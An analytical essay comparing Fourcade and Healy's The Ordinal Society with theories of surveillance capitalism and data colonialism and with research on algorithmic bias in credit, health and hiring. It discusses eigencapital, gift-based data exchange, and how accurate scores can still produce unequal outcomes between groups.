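# The Ordinal Society compared with surveillance capitalism, data colonialism and algorithmic bias research

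## What Fourcade and Healy mean by an ordinal society

*The Ordinal Society* is a 2024 book by the sociologists Marion Fourcade of the University of California, Berkeley, and Kieran Healy of Duke University. It examines what happens to a society when organizations can measure much of what people do and use the measurements to rank them. Credit scores are the most familiar example; driver ratings, follower counts and dating apps are newer ones. In their summary of the book, Fourcade and Healy treat all of these as parts of one arrangement, a society "oriented toward, justified by, and governed through measurement".

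In the debate over what is wrong with the data economy, Fourcade and Healy emphasize ranking. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2025) observes in *Every Relevant Detail* that they write about hierarchy, while most writing on digital life is about control. Shoshana Zuboff had already called the data economy surveillance capitalism, an order that takes human experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping behavior. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias had called it data colonialism, a new stage of colonialism that appropriates human life through data. Other researchers had been documenting algorithmic bias, the systematic disadvantage that some automated decision systems impose on social groups.

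### From credit scores to a theory of society

The theory began with American consumer credit. In *Classification Situations* (2013, reprinted 2017), Fourcade and Healy took up an old problem in sociology, what puts people in different classes. Marx's answer was ownership of the means of production. Max Weber's was looser. He held that people belong to the same class when a common cause shapes their life chances, and that this cause lies in what they can bring to a market. Fourcade and Healy thought Weber had overlooked that somebody has to decide which position in the market a person gets. By the end of the twentieth century, American lenders were making that decision with formal scoring systems. Fourcade and Healy used the term "classification situation" for a person's position in a system of categories or scores that affects their chances in life.

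The history of credit shows why Fourcade and Healy wanted a new term. Lenders once mainly decided whether to approve or refuse a loan, and redlining shut out whole neighborhoods, usually because of race. In the 1970s Congress barred lenders from using race, sex or marital status, and lenders turned to scores computed from each borrower's own record. A lender that uses scores has less need to refuse risky borrowers because it can charge them more. They quote a British trade magazine advising banks to stop lending cheaply to reliable accountants and lawyers and to look for the customers they used to turn away.

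Their evidence for what followed is uneven. Between 1989 and 2007, the share of households in the poorest fifth with a bank account for everyday payments rose from 56% to 75%. The number of payday loan shops, which typically lent at annualized rates above 400%, rose from 2,000 in 1996 to 23,600 in 2007. But deregulation caused much of this expansion, and payday lenders are weak evidence of the power of scoring, since one customer in the focus groups that the article cites remarked that they did no credit checks. The better evidence is that, from the late 1980s, the gap between the interest rates paid by high-score and low-score borrowers widened enormously for mortgages, car loans and consumer loans.

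*Seeing like a market* (2017) extended the argument from credit to any market in which firms hold detailed records on individuals. The 2024 book also applied it to politics, friendship and people's sense of who they are.

### Kinds and ranks

Two kinds of classification recur throughout this work. Nominal classification sorts people or things into unordered categories, such as blood types, nationalities and library subject headings. Ordinal classification places them higher or lower on a scale, as exam results and hotel stars do. The word "ordinal" is a little loose here, since a credit score of 720 looks like a quantity, but the argument depends on the lender reading it as a position above some borrowers and below others. Ordinalization is the spread of such scoring and ranking as the usual way to allocate opportunities and judge people.

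The two sorts are hard to separate in practice. Healy said on the physicist Sean Carroll's *Mindscape* podcast that people have to name things before they can rank them, and that they rarely leave a set of names unranked for long. Rankings also produce categories. A lender cuts a continuous score at some threshold to separate prime from subprime borrowers, and an airline uses miles in the same way to create Gold and Platinum members. *Categories All the Way Down* (2017), a short companion paper by Fourcade and Healy, calls scores and classifications dual to one another, and adds that after enough rounds of turning one into the other, it becomes hard to tell which came first.

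These practices predate computers. Credit agencies were placing firms in ordered classes in the nineteenth century, and New York Life adopted a numerical rating system for insurance applicants in about 1903. Fourcade and Healy see something new in firms' ability to collect records continuously, hold individual files and aggregate statistics together, and pass both from one institution to another. Healy also likes the coincidence that the French word for computer, *ordinateur*, comes from a word for a God who brings order to the world. A Latin professor at the Sorbonne suggested it in the 1950s, when IBM's French branch needed a name for its new machine.

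### From a digital trace to a deserved outcome

The process starts when some activity leaves a record. Before 2009, a Facebook user congratulated a friend by typing a comment. The Like button turned the same gesture into something the company could count, an example Viljoen takes from page 61 of the book. Users cooperate in much of this recording under what Fourcade and Healy call the Maussian bargain, in which they give personal data in return for a free service offered like a gift.

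Organizations then gather far more of these records than they know how to use. Fourcade and Healy attribute this to the data imperative, the belief in organizations that they must collect data whether or not they have a use for it. Céleste Bonnamy's 2025 review of *The Ordinal Society* notes that Fourcade and Healy describe the habit as partly ceremonial. They draw on a line of organizational sociology which holds that firms adopt practices to look like proper modern firms. Consultants recommend data collection, and competitors already do it. In Fourcade and Healy's account, the strongest pressure comes from technology: "we do these things because we can". Their explanation differs only partly from one based on profit-seeking, because the managers who hoard the data still expect it to be profitable one day.

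Next, analysts use models to turn the records into scores. The models use whatever predicts the outcome, whether or not it causes it, and they don't have to start from demographic groups. In Viljoen's illustration, an advertising system files her under "buys cat food" and "lives in Ann Arbor" but has no field for her sex. There is a separate dispute over how far such details bring race, sex and class back into the scores.

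Firms use the scores to decide what to offer each person and at what price. A credit check can determine whether someone gets a phone contract or a lease. It can also count in a job application, although credit scores weren't designed for hiring. Credit records affect a person's chances of getting work and housing, which in turn affect their ability to pay bills and therefore their later scores.

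The outcome comes to look deserved because the score records conduct, and people treat conduct as a choice. One borrower misses a payment through bad luck and another has a parent who pays the bill, but the file records both outcomes as the borrower's own behavior. Those whom Fourcade and Healy call "well classified" tend to find the results both convenient and right. Those lower down get harsher treatment, which also looks deserved.

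This last step has the weakest support. In the 2010 focus groups reported in *Classification Situations*, Black customers of payday lenders were more inclined than white customers to accept the terms. One Black customer called the business fair "because you go in there knowing", while white customers talked of "loans from hell". Fourcade and Healy trace the difference to a long history of banks rejecting Black applicants. This is a good explanation of why people resign themselves to bad terms, but it doesn't show that they believe they have earned them. In 2017, Fourcade and Healy acknowledged that only "fragments, shreds and patches of a possible future" existed in practice.

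### TrueSkill, and what changes outside the game

The book's clearest worked example is TrueSkill, a method for rating players on the Xbox network that Microsoft patented in the early 2000s. TrueSkill extended established methods, which rated players from two-person contests, to games with more players. After each game, it updates the players' ratings based on the result. Microsoft uses these ratings both to list the best players on a public leaderboard, which gives the others something to aim at, and to match each player with opponents of similar skill, so that few games are hopeless or dull. Viljoen quotes Fourcade and Healy's verdict on page 267 that TrueSkill is a "near perfect exemplar" of an ordinalizing system.

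Fourcade and Healy say the general tendency is to carry such methods "from the closed to the open world". A game is a closed world because its designers define winning and can adjust the rules until the ratings work as intended. Outside games, winning and losing are less clearly defined and the stakes are higher.

Microsoft and the players rated by its TrueSkill system both want even matches. A lender wants a profitable match, which may well be an expensive loan to somebody who will struggle to repay it. A player who keeps losing drops in the ratings and meets weaker opponents, so the next win becomes more likely. A low credit score can instead make a borrower's position worse, because the borrower pays more interest, and Fourcade and Healy argue that people on bad terms are more likely to remain bad risks.

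Problems arise earlier in ranking job applicants, because there is no agreed final score. An employer who ranks them by software has to choose a proxy for being good at the work, and applicants may never learn what it was. Ride-hailing companies use the ratings that passengers and drivers give each other to match them, much as Microsoft matches players, but a driver's rating also affects their livelihood. Viljoen connects this to power, since whoever builds the ranking also decides what counts as success. A player accepts Microsoft's definition of winning by choosing to play, but most people need work, credit and housing, so they have little choice about being ranked for them.

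### Eigencapital

If good scores bring advantages, they are something like an asset. Fourcade and Healy call this asset eigencapital, the advantage a person draws from how data systems measure and place them. They adapted the idea from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that families pass on cultural capital as well as money. Cultural capital is an ease with the tastes and manners of the dominant groups, which children of those groups absorb at home and which helps them throughout their lives. Bourdieu insisted that it was hard to measure and visible mainly in its effects.

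Fourcade and Healy proposed that a good digital record has similar effects, getting its holder better prices and kinder treatment. But this capital consists of numbers from the start. "Eigen" comes from the algebra behind such numbers. If a person's standing depends on the standing of those who vouch for them, then standing appears on both sides of an equation, *Ax = λx*, where the table *A* records who vouches for whom, *x* lists everyone's standing and *λ* is a scaling factor. The solution *x* is called an eigenvector. Google's original method of ranking web pages uses this idea, and related techniques reduce hundreds of measurements of a person to a few coordinates.

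Eigencapital is easy to confuse with a classification situation. Eigencapital is a resource for the person who has it, whereas firms create classification situations based on what they can earn from them. People with gambling problems, for example, may have very little eigencapital, yet companies pay well for lists of them.

Fourcade and Healy call the people at the bottom the lumpenscoretariat, after Marx's lumpenproletariat. Bonnamy describes them as people with very low scores, who therefore lack the privileges that eigencapital brings. The 2013 article also included people with no score. Having no record can be as awkward as having a bad one, and avoiding tracking can make even a middle-class customer look suspicious. The sociologist Janet Vertesi tried to keep all digital traces of her pregnancy from companies. When her husband went to buy $500 of Amazon gift cards with cash to pay for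 a stroller, the shop told him that it had to report the transaction to the authorities.

In *The digitalizing process*, a contribution to a symposium on the book, Nitsan Chorev (2025) takes this capital to be a single ranking that sums up everything a person does online, and she does not see who would want one. A credit card company and a university admissions office need to know different things, and she argues that detailed data is useful because each can build a measure to suit itself. She finds little evidence of a move toward a total score, except perhaps in China's social credit system. She also thinks that Fourcade and Healy neglect Bourdieu's question of how people convert one kind of capital into another, as when the newly rich send their children to elite schools. A single total hides such conversions, so she considers an online influencer who turns popularity into income a better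 case to study.

In *Keeping score* (2025), Fourcade and Healy reply that they never meant eigencapital to be a single number. They say a credit score is part of eigencapital, just as a diploma is part of cultural capital, but gives a poor picture of the whole. Even within credit, the United States has many competing scores, and China has several social credit systems. Fourcade and Healy agree with Chorev about conversion, and add that advantages already expressed as numbers should be easier to turn into money.

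Fourcade and Healy's published work mostly supports their reply. *Seeing like a market* stated in 2017 that this capital "does not boil down to a single measure", and on page 117 of the book they deny that anyone gathers all the data in one place. But Chorev's reading has some basis, because the book also refers to the "totality" of a person's dealings with the digital economy, and Bonnamy, a friendly reviewer, also understood eigencapital as a composite score. If eigencapital is a family of separate scores, as they reply, calling it one form of capital makes sense only if a good position in one system tends to help in others. A good credit score can help people rent homes and find jobs as well as borrow, but it is far less clear whether game ratings or follower counts help outside their own systems.

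### Pervasive, but not totalizing

Fourcade and Healy also argue that ranking can be pervasive in the ordinal society as a whole without being totalizing, that is, without forcing every action and experience into one template. People use systems in ways the designers did not foresee, and situations rarely fit the template. They call ordinalization in practice "patchy" and often "broken" (p. 261, quoted by Viljoen). Healy similarly told Carroll that people tend to overflow the systems around them, sometimes with good results and sometimes with bad ones, as when white supremacists find one another online.

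Fourcade and Healy do assert that measurement has become the default. In the 2025 reply they describe scoring as "increasingly the first and most legitimate choice" of firms, governments, civil society organizations and individuals. Their wording is a little loose here, since they then call this default status itself totalizing. The sensible reading is that they deny that scores rule every life but hold that organizations now turn to scores first. Even that may hold better in some settings than in others. In the same symposium, Greta Krippner doubts it for insurance, and Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra asks whether it holds in Mexico or Brazil, where credit scores matter but there is no direct equivalent of Credit Karma, the service Americans use to track theirs. Fourcade and Healy agree that countries differ and that their two main cases are the United States and China.

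According to Viljoen, the book has to show that ranking is a central feature of life in a computerized society, and that how or why computer systems rank people differs in some way from how earlier societies created order. She finds the case largely persuasive, though she thinks Fourcade and Healy argue neither point directly. Their bolder claim, which underlies both points, is that ranking is a social form with effects of its own. They argue that firms seeking profit helped start it, but that courts, schools and ordinary users have adopted it for their own reasons, and that the positions it creates change people's lives in ways that their class, race or sex had not already determined. The claim fails if scores only pass on existing inequalities, or if ranking spreads only where it is profitable.

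## Whether personal data is taken or given

Ranking people requires personal data, and companies have obtained enormous amounts of it at very little cost. Zuboff argues that they took it in secret. Couldry and Mejias also think companies took it, but they regard such taking as capitalism's oldest practice. In their 2020 article *A Maussian bargain*, Fourcade and Kluttz counter that people often hand over the data themselves in return for what looks like a gift.

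### Google's leftover data

Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, dates surveillance capitalism to Google's early years. In her 2019 article *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, she says Google logged what people searched for and at first treated the logs as waste. The company's engineers then learned to use them to improve the search engine. Zuboff considers this a fair arrangement because users got back all the value of their data as better results.

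When the dot-com bust came, Google had many users but little revenue, and its investors were losing patience. In 2001 it began using its user logs to predict which ads users were likely to click. Zuboff calls the data used in this way behavioral surplus, meaning data collected beyond what is needed to provide a service. Companies turn this surplus into what she calls prediction products, which are forecasts of what people will do now, soon or later, and sell them to businesses. The first successful one was the click-through rate, a forecast of how often people would click on an ad. Users neither buy nor sell in this trade, and Zuboff describes them as the source of its raw material rather than as the product.

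Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff attributes the growth to behavioral surplus, the data Google collected beyond what it needed to improve its services. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive at the time, gave more credit to the auctions in which advertisers bid for space. The revenue figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

Zuboff's evidence of secrecy is better. Former Google executive Douglas Edwards recalled that co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot" and so threaten the company's ability to gather data. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, Zuboff (2022) also cites a 2003 Google patent application. It describes ways to infer facts about users even when they had withheld them for privacy reasons, and it is hard to see how users could have given Google those withheld facts.

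Zuboff's 2022 article restates the theory more harshly. She now calls the taking theft and traces four stages that follow from it. Companies first turn behavior into a commodity, then concentrate the knowledge they derive from it, then use that knowledge to influence people remotely, and finally become powerful enough to overrule governments. She argues that regulating disinformation and other later harms one by one will fail because they grow out of the first stage, so democracies have to abolish the extraction itself.

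Zuboff also answers the objection that users agreed to all this by arguing that what they knowingly share is insignificant compared with what companies capture or infer without their knowledge. Her best example is real-time bidding, the automated auction that decides which ad appears as a web page loads. To attract bids, ad companies broadcast details about the person viewing the page to recipients hardly anyone could list. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimated that this exposes the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times. But the European figure is about half the American one, which suggests that data protection law may be more effective than she allows.

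Zuboff thinks competition pushes companies beyond predicting behavior to modifying it, because the surest way to predict what people will do is to influence it. In the game *Pokémon Go*, for instance, restaurants and shops paid to have players led to their doors. How well this works is a separate question from how companies got the data.

Zuboff has since extended the argument to artificial intelligence. El País headlined a December 2025 interview with her statement that AI is surveillance capitalism "continuing to evolve and expand". In an essay for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, she points to OpenAI's plan to test ads in its chatbot and to Google's use of Gmail and Drive data for personalization, which Google says is opt-in. She also quotes the campaign group Privacy International, which argues that companies built generative AI by scraping personal data. By July 2026 she was demanding abolition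 still more emphatically, comparing the task in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (Zuboff, 2026) with ending child labor and slavery.

### A rogue capitalism, or the usual kind

In an interview with the British innovation foundation Nesta, *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism "a rogue capitalism". The phrase is a little surprising, because she also says that capitalism has always grown by turning things outside the market into things for sale. She takes this idea from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who described how human activity became labor and nature became real estate, and she extends it to private experience.

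Zuboff's 2019 article calls the new version of capitalism rogue because it no longer needs the people it exploits in the ways that earlier firms did. She uses the five-dollar day that Henry Ford paid his workers to symbolize the older arrangement. Industrial firms needed people as employees and customers, which gave them some reason to treat people decently. Google's paying customers are advertisers. Its users depend on it, but in her view it owes them nothing in return.

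Couldry, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, and Mejias, of the State University of New York at Oswego, start the history much earlier. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they argue that industrial capitalism grew out of several centuries of colonial seizure. European empires treated land, metals and people's labor as theirs to take, and the proceeds helped pay for industrialization. In their view, companies now treat daily life the same way, as a freely available resource. They compare terms of service to the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read to Indigenous people in a language the listeners didn't know, telling them to submit or face war. Users likewise must accept terms that nobody can be expected to understand.

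Couldry and Mejias use the word "colonialism" literally, and see data collection as a continuation of colonial history. They accept that it lacks the mass violence of conquest, but say it serves the same function of taking resources on a huge scale and building a new economic order on them. Zuboff comes close to this view when she writes that "we are the native peoples now", but she means it as a comparison.

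In *Data Grab* (2024), Couldry and Mejias apply the argument to generative AI, whose developers collected other people's writing and images without asking. They also describe the stories that make such taking acceptable. Empires said they were bringing civilization, and technology companies now promise convenience, connection and scientific progress. Couldry and Mejias can therefore answer the objection that digital services are useful and often free by pointing out that colonizers also brought gifts.

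Zuboff treats surveillance capitalism as a deviation from earlier capitalism, but Couldry and Mejias have the stronger case that it is a continuation. The decent capitalism that Zuboff uses as her standard was real for Ford's workers, but rubber and sugar also came from people whom no employer needed as customers. If capitalism normally takes without giving anything in return, closing Google's advertising business would leave much of the problem in place, because employers would still monitor workers and logistics companies would still track drivers.

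Couldry and Mejias's comparison with colonial land seizure is weaker on what the victims lose. People who lost their land could no longer farm it, but someone whose clicks a company has copied can go on clicking. Zuboff describes the loss more exactly. She says companies have taken "decision rights", the power to choose what to disclose and what to keep private. The colonial account also fits the geography poorly. In their 2025 reply to critics, Fourcade and Healy say targeted advertising is likely to be much less pervasive in poorer countries than in the United States. In this respect, the people whose data is most heavily collected live in the country that owns the companies collecting it. Couldry and Mejias accept that data colonialism reaches everyone, including people in the former colonial powers. Their position is consistent, but it makes "colonialism" describe a method of taking more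 than a relation between peoples.

### Accumulation by gift

Fourcade and Daniel Kluttz, a colleague at Berkeley, began with the fact that people gladly sign up for these services, which neither theory of taking easily explains. People accept invitations from friends, post photographs and fill in profiles, and most don't feel robbed. If this is robbery, Fourcade and Kluttz write, it is taking place "with a velvet glove". The geographer David Harvey had used "accumulation by dispossession" for the way capital grows by stripping people of what they have. Fourcade and Kluttz proposed "accumulation by gift" for what happens online.

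They borrowed the idea from the French sociologist Marcel Mauss, whose essay *The Gift* appeared in 1925. Mauss studied societies in which gifts served many of the purposes that contracts and markets serve elsewhere. He found that these gifts only appeared voluntary. People had to give, accept, and eventually give something back. Refusing a gift was close to declaring war, because it meant refusing the relationship. Nobody fixed the size or date of the return, which kept the two sides tied together. Unlike a customer who has paid for a loaf of bread, someone who has accepted a favor can never be quite sure that the debt is settled.

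Free digital services create a similar tie. The company gives first, and users give data in return each time they come back. Because the service has no stated price, neither side can say when the user has given enough. Much of this data doesn't look like something given to the company, because users share their news with friends and their careers with professional contacts, and the company seems only to pass it along. But in a 2012 email, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that letting outside developers build on Facebook might be good for the world but was "not good for us unless people also share back to Facebook".

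Fourcade and Kluttz trace this arrangement partly to Silicon Valley's past. Programmers in the free software movement gave code away on principle and gained reputation and friends in return. When venture capital arrived, companies kept the habit of giving and found a way to profit from it.

The rest of their evidence comes from the San Francisco Bay Area. They interviewed 23 people, including company founders, engineers, privacy specialists and a regulator, for an average of an hour and forty minutes each. They also spent more than 55 hours at industry and academic events, and reviewed the changing terms on which Facebook and MySpace let outside developers use their systems. One founder, asked about harvesting personal data, replied impatiently, "you're getting it for free!" Another described his contact database as "a give-to-get model", in which users could look up other people's details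 only if they supplied some of their own.

These interviews show how people in the industry think about the exchange, but not how users do, because Fourcade and Kluttz did not interview a sample of ordinary users. Some of what they heard also fits Zuboff's account better than theirs. The founder with the contact database said his terms of service were broad enough to let the company collect anything in the signatures of users' emails, and that the company was storing this material without yet knowing what to do with it. He thought the company could also search users' inboxes for Amazon purchases, but he held back for fear that somebody would find out.

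Fourcade and Kluttz call the bargain unequal because one side designs the system and can change the terms, while the other can refuse only by giving up a good part of social life. They also call it misrecognized, a term from Bourdieu, who observed that gift exchange works only as long as everybody avoids examining it too closely. The giver can't mention the expected return, and the receiver prefers not to think about it. Online, this silence hides what the data is worth and makes the company's ownership of it seem natural.

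The gift account and the theft account can both be true of the same software, such as Facebook's Like button. On Facebook itself, users press it willingly, as a small gift to a friend. In 2010, Facebook let other websites install the button, which allowed the company to track users from site to site. People also give data willingly when they choose an emoji skin tone, another of the book's examples. They pick a tone to represent themselves, but the choice can also help a company guess their race.

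The gift account fails when the data is about someone who accepted nothing. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook, and its developer obtained data on as many as 87 million users because the quiz could also read the profiles of friends. By that upper estimate, more than 300 people lost data without being offered anything for each person who installed the quiz. Nearly everyone affected simply had their data taken, although Fourcade and Kluttz present the case as an example of their system of reciprocity at work.

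The Ordinal Society explicitly disagrees with Zuboff, most completely about reciprocity. She writes that surveillance capitalism has replaced reciprocity with dependency, while the book argues that it runs on reciprocity and that the dependency is a result. The book does not discuss Couldry and Mejias, so the contrast with data colonialism has to be inferred. It also limits its claims to industrialized economies and mainly American firms. A note acknowledges that underpaid workers in poorer countries who label data or moderate content are outside the gift relation. Work on data colonialism covers them more fully.

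### What people do when somebody asks them

*The Ordinal Society* adopts the gift argument and gives more weight to what users want. In Viljoen's summary in *Every Relevant Detail*, Fourcade and Healy argue that the early dream of a decentralized web failed partly because few people wanted to "build a little online homestead". People preferred services that made life easy, even if that meant giving up data and control.

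Chorev agrees that people often surrender data willingly. But she objects that they only have a real choice between privacy and participation if they know what they give up by participating, and companies give them misleading or incomplete information. She also thinks Fourcade and Healy too readily accept the industry's premise that a service can't profitably let people share with their friends unless it also shares with everyone else. Countries regulate this differently, so the connection between the two kinds of sharing is less fixed than the book implies. In their reply, Fourcade and Healy repeat that people took up the technology "of their own accord" and add that the turn to advertising was not inevitable. They do not directly answer the objection that people don't know what they are giving up.

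Chorev is right that many people are misinformed. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed about 1,500 American internet users for *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015) and found that some 65% did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without their permission. But better information would not necessarily change what people do. In the same survey, those who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to accept a discount for their data when the researchers described a realistic case.

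Turow and colleagues explain this as resignation. They classed 58% of their sample as resigned, meaning that these people wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. In the same sample, 91% rejected the idea that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information without their knowledge. These figures count against the view that users have weighed the exchange and found it reasonable. They fit Zuboff's description of a "psychic numbing" among people who see no way out, and they are compatible with Fourcade and Kluttz's account, which cites the survey and lists resignation among the reasons people don't challenge the exchange. But resigned users see the exchange clearly enough and dislike it, so they are not misrecognizing it.

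In her Carr-Ryan Center essay, Zuboff reports that 88.8% of more than 5,000 young voters in five countries ranked privacy as the most important of ten rights. This figure is more striking but deserves less weight. It would leave only about 11% to rank any other right first, including free elections and equality before the law. It sounds more like the share who called privacy important. Under either reading, people can say in a survey that they value privacy and still trade it away.

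Defaults are better evidence because they show what people do. Fourcade and Kluttz cite a study by Fred Stutzman and colleagues (2013) that tracked what Facebook users made public. Users had been revealing less each year, but between 2009 and 2010 the share of profiles that publicly showed details such as hometown and favorite movies doubled. This happened because Facebook had changed the default setting, not because users had become more generous, so "taken" is the better word for this kind of disclosure.

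Apple came closer to testing this directly in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. About a year later, the analytics firm Flurry estimated that roughly a quarter of users worldwide agreed, while AppsFlyer, which counted differently, put the share at nearly half. Even on the higher figure, most people refused, which supports Zuboff's claim that this kind of tracking had depended on nobody asking. The result is less damaging to the gift account than it looks, because Apple forbids apps to shut out people who refuse. Users could keep using an app without giving this data in return, whereas Mauss's theory concerns what people do when refusing would mean losing the relationship.

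In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and made the offers real for some of them. With everyone else still active, the students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. When the researchers asked about an arrangement in which the other students at their university would leave too, the average student was willing to pay $28 to have everyone, themselves included, off TikTok, and $10 to have everyone off Instagram. From the first amounts alone, an economist would normally conclude that the students valued the apps highly.

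The experiment was about using the apps and did not put a price on data, but it explains how people can keep accepting a gift they would rather nobody had offered. The pressure comes from other users, as Fourcade and Kluttz argued, and it works without any company deceiving anyone. This also limits what Chorev's remedy could achieve, because a student who knew exactly what TikTok collected would still face pressure from friends who use it.

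## Whether the fault lies in biased scores or in scoring itself

The scores that firms compute from people's data can treat some groups worse than others, whether companies took the data or people gave it away. Research on algorithmic bias has documented this in detail, and much of it measures unequal errors or outcomes and tries to correct them. Safiya Noble, Ruha Benjamin and Virginia Eubanks see the systems as expressions of a racial and class hierarchy that better software will not remove. Fourcade and Healy are closer to these three, and add that a score can be accurate and still do harm.

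### Errors that engineers can fix

The best-known audit examined commercial software that American health systems and insurers use to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, such programs cover roughly 200 million people a year. Outsiders rarely get to examine one, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on detailed data from a widely used program. The study found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The program predicted what each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had worse access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill White patients, and the program scored them as healthier than they were.

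Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Seeing how to fix it required no theory of society, because the designers had used a convenient proxy for illness and could choose a better one.

Bias in hiring software can also change quickly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to call back applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants came in pairs, identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored the White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, four showed no clear gap and nine favored the Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training caused the reversal, and they count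 a gap in either direction as unequal treatment. The trend is less certain than the individual gaps because only one model dates from 2023, but developers seem able to shift this kind of bias.

Identical résumés isolate the effect of a name, but real applicants from different groups often have different résumés, partly because of earlier discrimination. A model could therefore pass this test and still reject Black applicants more often.

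Better prediction can also help people at the bottom. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used credit score with their own machine-learning model and found that the standard score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor-quality data better, and these groups rose in the ranking as a result. At least part of their disadvantage therefore came from the inaccuracy of the standard score.

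### A hierarchy that better software leaves in place

Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, wrote a companion article to the hospital audit. She accepted its numbers but objected to the idea that Black patients "cost less", because in her view the health system valued them less. Her book *Race After Technology* (2019) argues that new technology can reproduce racial inequality while seeming more objective than the practices it replaces.

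Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) started with search engines, after she found that a Google search for "black girls" returned pornography. She later applied the argument to credit in Marketplace's *Credit scores and the bias behind them* (2022), explaining that if lenders have long refused a group or sold it predatory loans, a member's profile may look like a bad risk, "and you will be dinged".

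Eubanks, a political scientist, studied American welfare, homelessness and child-protection systems for *Automating Inequality* (2018). When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people could lose their benefits over a small paperwork mistake because the state treated it as a failure to cooperate. She compares such systems with the nineteenth-century poorhouse, which also monitored and punished people for being poor.

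This work explains why errors so often fall on the same people, which a single audit can't do. It is less useful for deciding which system to change first or whether a change has worked, and the measurements are indispensable for both. Some designers of fairness tests accept part of the argument. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus (2020) write in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that a more accurate model for predictive policing would leave many ethical problems of criminal justice unsolved.

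Fourcade and Healy cite both Eubanks and Benjamin with approval. In their reply to Chorev and other critics, they draw on Eubanks for the point that relying on public benefits exposes the poor to intrusive and punitive data collection. *Tales of light and darkness* (Fourcade and Healy 2025), a reply to a second set of reviewers, recommends Benjamin's later book *Imagination* for its approach to confronting oppressive institutions. That citation is weaker evidence of agreement because it concerns resistance rather than bias. They disagree much more clearly with the hope of correcting scores. Bonnamy reports that they argue neither adjusting the algorithms nor teaching people to game them can overcome the structural inequalities behind the results.

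### An accurate score and an unequal result

Race and class can affect a lender's model even if it has no field for either. Both influence whether a relative can cover a bill, how steady someone's work is and much else that leaves small traces in that person's records. Fourcade and Healy say that collecting such traces gradually rebuilds "the ground truth of social structure" out of tiny pieces (*The Ordinal Society*, p. 241, quoted in *Every Relevant Detail*).

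An invented example makes the mechanism clearer. A lender uses a score to sort borrowers into three bands, which pay 5%, 10% or 20% interest on a one-year loan. The score is accurate, in the sense that borrowers in the same band default equally often whichever group they belong to, and the lender doesn't know anybody's group. In group A, 70% of borrowers fall into the cheapest band, 20% into the middle one and 10% into the most expensive. In group B, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. The average rates are then:

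Group A: 0.70 × 5% + 0.20 × 10% + 0.10 × 20% = 7.5%

Group B: 0.30 × 5% + 0.40 × 10% + 0.30 × 20% = 11.5%

On a $10,000 loan, the average member of group A pays $750 in interest and the average member of group B pays $1,150. An auditor who compared two borrowers with the same score would find that the lender treated them identically.

Even among borrowers who repay in full, a larger share of group B pays the top rate. Suppose that 2%, 6% and 15% of borrowers in the three bands default. About 9% of the borrowers in group A who repay in full then pay the top rate, compared with about 28% in group B, because the lender can't tell them apart from those in their band who will default. Charging everyone the same rate would close the gap, but safer borrowers would then pay for other people's defaults. More accurate data can't settle which of these arrangements is fair.

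Real credit scores resemble the example. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records with census and tax data for more than 25 million people. The score they studied can't use race, income or address, yet in 2020 it averaged 719 for White Americans and 621 for Black Americans. The gap was already there by age 25 and came mainly from missed payments, most commonly on phone, television and utility bills. By age 30, 73% of Black people had a payment at least 90 days overdue on their credit report, compared with 36% of White people. The pieces may be tiny, as Fourcade and Healy say, but they add up to a large difference between groups.

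Income and wealth explained at most about a third of these gaps. Bakker and colleagues also followed children whose families moved. The longer children lived in a place where people usually repaid their debts, the more likely they were to repay as adults, even if they didn't earn more. Childhood surroundings seem to cause at least half of the differences between hometowns, although the evidence that they also explain racial gaps is only suggestive. These findings weaken the idea that a credit score measures individual merit, because nobody chooses where to grow up. They also fit Fourcade and Healy's description of the remaining gap between groups as a measure of advantages and disadvantages built up over a very long time (p. 245).

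Among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell behind on their debts over the next four years, compared with 47% of White borrowers. By this test, scores are too high for Black borrowers as a group, and correcting them would widen the racial gap. But when Bakker and colleagues compared people with the same later repayment, Black borrowers still had lower scores. An earlier version of the study, by Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), noted that two definitions of algorithmic bias gave opposite results.

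Albanesi and Vamossy's more accurate model narrowed the disadvantage of minority borrowers, so greater accuracy doesn't always harm them, though it is a separate aim from equality. Both findings may hold, because better use of sparse data can raise the scores of reliable borrowers whom the old score underrated, while other information can lower the scores of people the old score overrated.

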